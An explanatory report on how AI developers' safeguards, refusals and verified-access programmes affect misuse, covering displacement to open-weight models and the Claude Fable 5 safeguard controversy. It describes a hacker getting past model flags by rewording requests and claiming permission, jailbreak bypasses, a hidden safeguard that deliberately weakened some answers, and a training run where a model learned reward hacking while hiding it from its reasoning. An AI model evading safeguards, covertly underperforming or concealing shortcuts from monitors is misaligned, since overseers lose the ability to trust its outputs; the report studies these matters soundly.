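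Safeguards can still block approved users by mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic told a member that its safeguards might have wrongly blocked their work even if their approval covered it, and gave them a form to report the block (Anthropic, 2026). Such reports may improve the safeguards over time, but they won't help someone who needs an answer within the hour.

Privacy is another obstacle. Anthropic's programme normally requires Anthropic to keep customers' data so that it can look for misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may also limit its most permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain. Developers have good reason for these rules, since someone could steal an approved account or lie on an application. But a log from a real attack may contain working passwords, which a customer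 may not want to send to anyone. Running a model locally avoids this problem, but then the developer can't notice misuse.

### Does verified access improve defence?

There is good evidence that verified access removes refusals. For example, GPT-6 Astra completed a much larger share of exploit tasks with the access given to vetted defenders. But those tasks measured whether the model could demonstrate a flaw, and a security team also has to find the flaws that matter and fix them before an attacker exploits them.

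There is much less evidence about defence itself. OpenAI's May announcement relies on the sample answers and praise from companies such as Cisco, Intel and Snyk, whose executives say the models help them work faster. The executives give no figures, and businesses that chose to join a programme are likely to speak well of it. In April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. This growth shows demand, but not how many threats participants found that they would otherwise have missed.

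In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that this was meant to give them time to repair flaws before attackers could get similar models. To test whether it worked, we would need to know which flaws the organisations repaired in that time and which of those flaws attackers would otherwise have used.

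Neither OpenAI's May announcement nor Anthropic's programme page reports how often safeguards still block approved members, how much sooner those members detect attacks, or how many of them misuse their access. The companies could collect some of this from their own records. The student competition's organisers already score each team's defence, so they could also test the effect of verified access directly by giving it to a random half of the teams and counting the attacks each half missed.

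## Where does the risk go when a system refuses?

When hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in, the responders switched to an open-weight model and finished the work. Someone planning a crime can do the same, so the harm a refusal prevents depends on what the person does next, most of which the developer's logs don't record.

### What a refused person can do

Suppose a system blocks a request from someone who really does mean harm. There are four possible outcomes:

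- **The person gives up.** The refusal has prevented the harm.
- **The person tries again** on the same service.
- **The person moves to another tool**, such as a different model or a search engine.
- **The behaviour continues in a form nobody measures.** A fraudster might stop asking for complete scam messages and ask only for translations of ordinary-looking sentences. The number of blocked requests falls, but the fraud goes on.

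*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker whose working files were obtained by the security group OALABS Research. The files showed that he had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission to do the work. The flags may have delayed him by a few minutes each, but he got what he wanted every time.

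### How much harm does a block prevent?

For people who switch tools, a simple formula gives the effect of a block:

harmful successes prevented = *B* × (1 − *s* × *e*).

*B* is the number of blocked attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, *s* is the share of people making those attempts who switch to an alternative, and *e* is how often they succeed with it, relative to the blocked system.

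Suppose a system blocks 800 such attempts, and 60% of the people switch to an alternative that is half as effective. Then 480 people switch and 240 of them succeed, so the block prevents 800 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 560 harmful successes. The table shows the result for other invented values.

| Share who switch | Alternative half as effective | Alternative 90% as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720 | 656 |
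| 60% | 560 | 368 |
| 90% | 440 | 152 |

The formula leaves out people who try again on the same service. If another 10% of the 800 reworded their requests and succeeded, the block would prevent 480 harmful successes instead of 560. The formula also treats every blocked attempt as one that would have succeeded. If only one in ten would have succeeded, all these figures would shrink to a tenth.

The relative success rate, *e*, should be measured among people who switch to an alternative. They are probably more determined or more skilled than those who give up, so a trial with ordinary volunteers could underestimate how useful the alternative is to those who switch.

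Switching has another cost. A developer that hosts a model can review accounts, ban users and warn potential victims, but it can do none of this for someone running a model at home. Let *c* be the share of the *B* attempts that the developer's monitoring would have stopped if the system had answered. The formula becomes

harmful successes prevented = *B* × (1 − *c* − *s* × *e*).

If monitoring would have stopped a quarter of the 800, only 600 would have succeeded without the block. If 60% switch to an alternative that is half as effective, 240 still succeed, so the block prevents 360 harmful successes. But if 90% switch to an alternative that is 90% as effective, 648 succeed, which is 48 more than without the block.

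When a system refuses a harmful request, the developer may lose sight of a user who goes elsewhere, but this is a weak reason to answer the request. Answering in order to watch the user prevents harm only if the developer notices in time, and few people would take that chance with a biological weapon. A refusal also leaves a record that the developer can use to investigate the account. Losing sight of users matters most for common, less severe misuse, where good alternatives exist and log reviews catch many offenders.

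### What alternatives are available?

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorists' use of the internet, published pilot results from a benchmark of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers used single prompts without jailbreaks, covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright 57% of the time. About a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. In 15% of cases, the answer contained a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by the requested content.

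These averages are a poor measure of displacement, because a person refused by one model can look for a more permissive one. Two of the 27 models were versions with their safety training deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They raise the overall average, but they are also what a person might find after the other 25 had refused.

Refusals also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection) and about planning by AI agents. A developer that tracked only the explosives requests would miss help that the same person got with the rest of a plot.

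Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as lower bounds, because real users can ask again. That is reasonable for the share of requests that eventually get an answer, but less clearly so for harm, because a grader may find an answer useful even if no one could carry out a plot with it. The graders also compared the answers with web searches, not with other models, so the results do not provide a value for *e*.

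The organisation separately counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals don't show how many of the people involved had first been refused by another tool.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for modified models, using words such as "uncensored", and found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which people share a model's files. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

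The study then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on unsafe prompts about subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The modified models complied with 74.1% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The AI judge counted vague answers as compliance, so the 74.1% includes some answers too vague to help anyone.

The download figure is a poor guide to the number of people misusing such models. The search terms included "roleplay", which would pick up models made for games and fiction. One person may also download the same model many times, for example whenever they rent a new cloud computer. The figure could also be too low, because Hugging Face does not count people who use a copy that another company hosts.

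The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a mid-range graphics card and far smaller than the leading hosted models. A model that small may be nearly as good as the system that refused at an easy task, such as writing abusive messages, but almost useless for a difficult attack on a well-defended network. So *e* can be close to 1 for one kind of harm and close to 0 for another, even when the same person switches between the same two models.

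Larger open-weight models narrow the gap. Uren cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. He thinks the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now automate the work just as well with a model on his own computer.

The supply of modified models is also concentrated. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads, so acting against a few accounts could affect most of the supply, at least until other people uploaded the same files. But nobody can recall the copies people already have, whereas a developer can withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

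### Do people switch after a refusal?

The existence of permissive models does not show that users switch to them after a refusal. The hacker in Uren's account could have used open-weight models but stayed with hosted ones, which rarely blocked him.

The clearest published case of a plan that went ahead after a refusal is a covert online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the model refused and the user stopped asking. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators then found a hashtag from the status report on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists.

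It is less certain that the user switched to another model. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the campaign probably used Chinese models on local computers. OpenAI's own account describes the use of such models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, in a wider operation with at least hundreds of staff. For the Takaichi campaign, it concludes only that the work went ahead without ChatGPT, so a staff member could have finished the plan by hand.

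The campaign seems to have had little effect. By late November, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108. Factors other than the refusal could explain this. The user wrote that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Across all the campaigns in its report, OpenAI also found that reach depended mainly on how popular the posting accounts were, not on whether AI had written the posts.

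OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back. Developers' threat reports probably understate how often users switch to other systems, because anyone who switches entirely no longer appears in them.

Most of the other evidence is about people using several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says this had become more common among the groups the company banned. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The group had returned after an earlier ban, so it is also an example of trying again. But a group may combine models because each is good at a different job, so this evidence does not show that refusals pushed anyone from one model to another.

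People also get around limits on who may use a service. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, but its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based there, that connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The network used ChatGPT to write posts for a covert campaign against American data centres.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Fable's stricter safeguards may have pushed misuse towards the older models. But the newer models were available for only part of the period, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or novel, so they are not a fair sample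 of misuse.

None of these reports gives the share of refused users who switch to another system. A developer could partly estimate it by following accounts after a refusal and recording how many reword the request, stay for other purposes or leave. It would still need data from other companies to find out where the users who left went.

### Lessons from crime prevention

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because a police patrol or a better lock may simply send burglars to the next street. In 2003, Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed a measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from three places: the area with the new measure (*A*), a buffer zone around it (*B*) and a control area further away (*C*). With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after,

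WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀).

Dividing by the control area's figures removes changes that affected the whole city. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 100 to 110 in the buffer zone, while the control area stays at 200. The WDQ is 0.05 / −0.20 = −0.25, so for every four burglaries the measure prevented in the target area, one appeared nearby. If burglaries in the buffer zone had fallen to 90 instead, the WDQ would be +0.25, meaning that some of the benefit had spread, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

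When a measure works, a negative WDQ plays the same role as *s* × *e* in the formula for blocked requests. In the example with 800 attempts, *s* × *e* is 0.3, which corresponds to a WDQ of −0.3.

Displacement is less common than one might expect. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better lighting or locks. Of the 574 observations in those evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's target. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the target area with nearby areas, when crime did move, the increase nearby tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

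David Weisburd and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, placed observers in and around areas of Jersey City where police had cracked down on drug dealing or prostitution. They found little sign that the activity moved to the surrounding streets, where it tended to fall as well. In interviews, offenders said they were reluctant to work in unfamiliar places or feared the people who already worked there.

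Those barriers are much lower for someone switching AI tools. Opening another chatbot takes a minute and carries no risk of a fight over territory. Running a large open-weight model takes more skill and money, so the crime figures may be a better guide to that kind of switch. Diffusion of benefits could also happen if someone refused by one chatbot assumes all the others will refuse too, but nobody appears to have measured this.

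Cybercrime is a closer comparison. Uren describes Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that criminals use to spread malware. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, in May 2024, and it was back by October. Others returned within three to six months. After police shut down several rival services, some customers moved to Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program, which police disrupted in November 2025. The security firm Proofpoint noted that customers then had to spend time and effort rebuilding their attacks around a new tool.

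Such a delay can be useful even if everyone eventually switches. The formula gives the block no credit for delaying a crime by five months, although the victim may have repaired the flaw by then. Counting harmful successes within a fixed period, such as a year, would be a better measure for AI safeguards.

### Bans and age checks online

In 2015, Reddit banned several forums for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and another devoted to racism against black people. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues followed the users of these two forums and compared them with users of similar forums that Reddit had not banned. More of the banned forums' users than expected stopped posting on Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

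This is good evidence that the ban improved Reddit, but it cannot show whether the people who left became less hateful or behaved the same way elsewhere. An AI developer faces the same problem when a refused user closes their account.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) examines two other communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But posts by the people who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before.

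A count of displaced users doesn't show whether their attempts become more dangerous. If a refusal drives away most casual misusers but leaves the rest in a more extreme community, the number of harmful attempts could fall while the average attempt becomes more dangerous. Multiplying the number of people who switch by an average success rate misses this unless the calculation also includes how serious each harm is.

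The nearest parallel to switching chatbots is how people respond to age-verification laws, because the alternative is also one click away. Many American states now require pornography websites to check visitors' ages. David Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to compare these states with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states with similar earlier search patterns. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

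Each percentage is relative to a different starting level, and the data count searches rather than visits, so the figures do not mean that 48 out of every 51 people switched. The data also don't separate children, whom the laws aim to protect, from adults who dislike showing identification. Still, the pattern suggests that when the alternatives are free and easy to find, many people look for them.

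The method would apply to AI better than the numbers would. When a developer tightens a safeguard in some countries before others, researchers could compare searches for open-weight models and downloads of modified ones between the two groups of countries. Most of those searches and downloads would come from people with legitimate purposes, so the comparison would measure how many users leave, not how much harm moves to other models.

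### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Displacement can also happen inside a model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can often spot a shortcut by reading that reasoning. But if training penalises the model for what it writes there, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

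Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example. In a small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
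| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, while the solutions themselves pointed the other way.

The 61% fall is in how often certain terms appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model discussed openly. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 mentioned and 11 unmentioned. If the total rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions suggest, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Openly discussed shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, and hidden ones would have roughly quadrupled.

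In a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the silence. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because models can learn more shortcuts as training continues whether or not anyone penalises their reasoning. The runs were also small, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model.

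Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still penalise shortcuts it finds in the model's solutions, but the model may then learn shortcuts that those checks do not detect. The developer therefore also needs some checks that are not used in training.

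## What did the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 achieve, and at what cost?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied to a model. Within a month, the US government forced the company to withdraw the model and then allowed it back. Anthropic has loosened the safeguards several times since. The company, US officials and security experts argued about much of this in public, so the case is well documented, though most of the figures come from Anthropic.

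| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners |
| June 10 | After protests, Anthropic agrees to make a hidden safeguard visible |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
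| June 30 | The government lifts its order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology safeguards |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 replaces the cybersecurity safeguards with narrower ones |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 |

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Requests they flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic argued that the coverage had to be broad because much of this work is dual-use and because criminals who stand to make money will work hard to get past a safeguard.

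The cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic described in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attacks on a client's systems, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
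| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the classifiers block some |

Many of the blocks in the last two rows are deliberate. A classifier is never certain, so the developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 1 (these numbers are invented). If the system blocks anything above 0.5, an attacker who disguises a request well enough to score 0.4 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 stops that request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

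The margin also limits what a jailbreak can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow kind of request. If the margin is wide, someone who gets slightly past the threshold mostly gets answers to harmless questions.

In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it went further because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models with no special training outperformed software built for working with proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

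Harmful work in biology can also look like medicine. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know how to use this ambiguity to hide their work. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes.

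How much the biology block hurt users depends on the alternative. Anthropic says that without the block, it would have had to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. During that delay, Opus 4.8 would have been the best model available to biologists, so those whose questions went to it lost nothing. But compared with the narrower classifier that Anthropic finished in August, the block kept people with ordinary health questions from using a better model for about two months.

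### What the launch tests showed

Anthropic tested the classifiers on hacking tasks with fallback switched off, so a blocked request got no answer. Fable 5 made no progress on any of the tasks, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in this test. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests.

Outside researchers, who were offered rewards, also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and aims to make the search slow and expensive enough that it can notice the attempt.

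This is good evidence that Fable 5 was hard to misuse through known methods, but it doesn't show how many attackers the safeguards stopped.

### Who was affected?

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken block. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described the figure as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and reported seeing far more mistaken blocks in tests of legitimate security prompts. Common terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly listed software flaw, often triggered the fallback.

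Both accounts can be right, because the average fallback rate over all users can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. Suppose 3% of sessions involve security work and the system falls back in 90% of them. Those sessions add only 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate, so it could easily stay below 5% even if nearly every security professional was interrupted.

Anthropic's billing rules hint at where its classifiers wrongly blocked requests. As of September, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers blocked before any output, because its false-positive rates were lowest in those areas. It did not charge for requests that other classifiers, such as those for cybersecurity, blocked at the same stage.

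The safeguards also affected customers whose requests were never blocked. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It acknowledged that this hurt its relations with customers. In September it let eligible businesses use Fable without retention until a new system was ready. Under that system, customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review.

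### The safeguard users could not see

One safeguard operated without notifying users. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic.

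AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that it let Anthropic use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and agreed to make the safeguard visible.

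In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false positives, and warned that users might see more of them as it refined the visible version.

The effects of hidden safeguards are particularly hard to measure from outside. A user who gets a weakened answer can't tell whether the model was held back or just did badly, so they have nothing specific to complain about. A test of refusal rates would count the weakened answer as an ordinary one. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the 0.03% figure. Like the 5% figure, it was an average of effects that fell mostly on one profession.

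### Was the reported bypass serious?

On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

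The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic considered this minor because weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, the routine defensive work that it blocks as a precaution. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so nearly all new releases would stop if every company had to withdraw a model over one of them.

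David Sacks, a presidential adviser, took the opposite view. By his account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. That would make the bypass serious almost by definition. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and that they reluctantly issued the order after he refused.

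Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The news outlet Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that the White House suspected this. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the suspicion in their discussions of the bypass.

The disagreement is partly about what makes a breach serious. Anthropic judged the bypass by its uplift, while Sacks was concerned that the safeguard could be bypassed at all. Even a bypass that has let nothing important through is a reason to worry, because someone may find a more serious one. Anthropic's answer was in effect that it had two layers of safeguards and the bypass was in the outer one.

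The public evidence favours Anthropic on the specific flaws in Amazon's report. Its comparison with other models is direct, and the security experts who opposed the order made the same claim. The comparison is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, because a model that can find easy flaws may also find hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It also says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Sacks's opposing account, as Tom's Hardware reports it, includes no example of an attack that the bypass made possible.

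Anthropic's first statement also did not mention the exploit code that the company disclosed on June 30. It described the bypass as finding a few minor flaws that were already known. The code doesn't change the comparison with other models, but officials deciding whether to trust the company's assessment would have had reason to want to know about it.

### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by June 14, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Two days later the letter had nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

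The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified it. Stamos told Axios that the capability that alarmed officials seemed to be Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, which can help an attacker but also helps a security team understand what to fix. Only the restricted Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack. He also argued that Chinese models were not far behind, so American defenders were racing to repair flaws before others used them.

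These arguments are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 can do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, defenders could have used those models for the same work and lost little. The government's position has a similar problem, because a model powerful enough to justify an emergency order would also have been unusually valuable to defenders.

The letter's case is stronger for Mythos 5, whose users faced fewer safeguards. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in one release of Firefox. But Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, and said the order did not affect its other models. Partners who could go back to the older version may therefore have lost little. According to the letter, Fable 5's strict safeguards became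 a joke among security professionals on launch day, which suggests that few of them could rely on the model for security work.

Some of the possible harms would outlast the order. Peter Swire, a law and cybersecurity scholar at Georgia Tech, argued that blocking foreign banks from the best defensive tools could harm the United States, because attackers can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey feared that companies would stop relying on American suppliers and turn to Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) also judged that lifting the order could not undo the damage. None of them estimated the size of the damage, which would have been hard to do within weeks.

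### What did the new classifier prevent?

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

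By Anthropic's own reasoning, the 99% figure reflects very little prevented harm. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If Opus refused, an attacker could try another company's model. Programmers also faced more interruptions, though Anthropic did not publish how many.

The new classifier may still have been worth having, for benefits that a block rate doesn't measure. It might stop a more dangerous variation on the same technique, and it helped resolve the dispute with the government, so that people could use Fable 5 again.

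### A score for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for judging how serious the bypass was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune noted that the initial group did not include OpenAI. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if | Can the score change while the model stays the same? |
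|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It lets attackers do more than existing tools allow | Yes, it falls as other tools improve |
| Breadth | It works for many targets and kinds of attack | Mostly no |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Mostly no |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Yes, it rises if someone publishes it |

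The four scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0 regardless of the other criteria. Amazon's bypass would presumably have started at level 0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

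Capability gain and discoverability depend on the world outside the model, and they tend to move in opposite directions. A new jailbreak for a model well ahead of its rivals scores high on capability gain, and low on discoverability if only its discoverer knows it. A year later, the technique may be widely available online, and free tools may do the same job. An assessment therefore goes out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

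Measuring capability gain against other tools also lets one company's carelessness lower another's score. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable would no longer give an attacker anything new. As with marginal risk, each developer could then dismiss its own weaknesses because other developers have them too.

The score is more informative than an attack success rate because it accounts for what an attacker could already do. But it is still a prediction. None of the four criteria measures how many people have used a jailbreak or what they did with it, although Anthropic gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class.

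### Looser safeguards since August

The August update to the biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. After the update, users could get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and school biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

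The 85% fall in fallbacks is an improvement only if most of the eliminated fallbacks were mistakes. They probably were, since the original classifier had blocked nearly the whole subject of biology. Anthropic also checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but did not say how often it failed to. In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a drop in all biology fallbacks, but its later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure only to mistaken fallbacks, on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Readers can't tell whether both descriptions are accurate.

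The figure for the cybersecurity safeguards is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic told users of its programming tool Claude Code to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, and elsewhere in the announcement described the change as 60% fewer false positives. But part of the fall came from a change in policy, which reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software flaws, including some that Anthropic had previously tried to stop Fable from finding, though it still may not write exploits for them.

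Anthropic also published a rare comparison of the same model under different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The comparison understates the effect on Fable's own work, because Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards intercepted and may have earned some of Fable's points. The gap for an ordinary programmer could be larger or smaller, depending on how often their work resembles the tasks in the test.

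paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This is what one would expect if the classifiers protect Fable well, but it means that the safety of the whole system depends heavily on the weaker model behind it. It also suggests a limit to how far Anthropic can reduce the cost of a mistaken block by using a better fallback model, since attackers would get the better model too.

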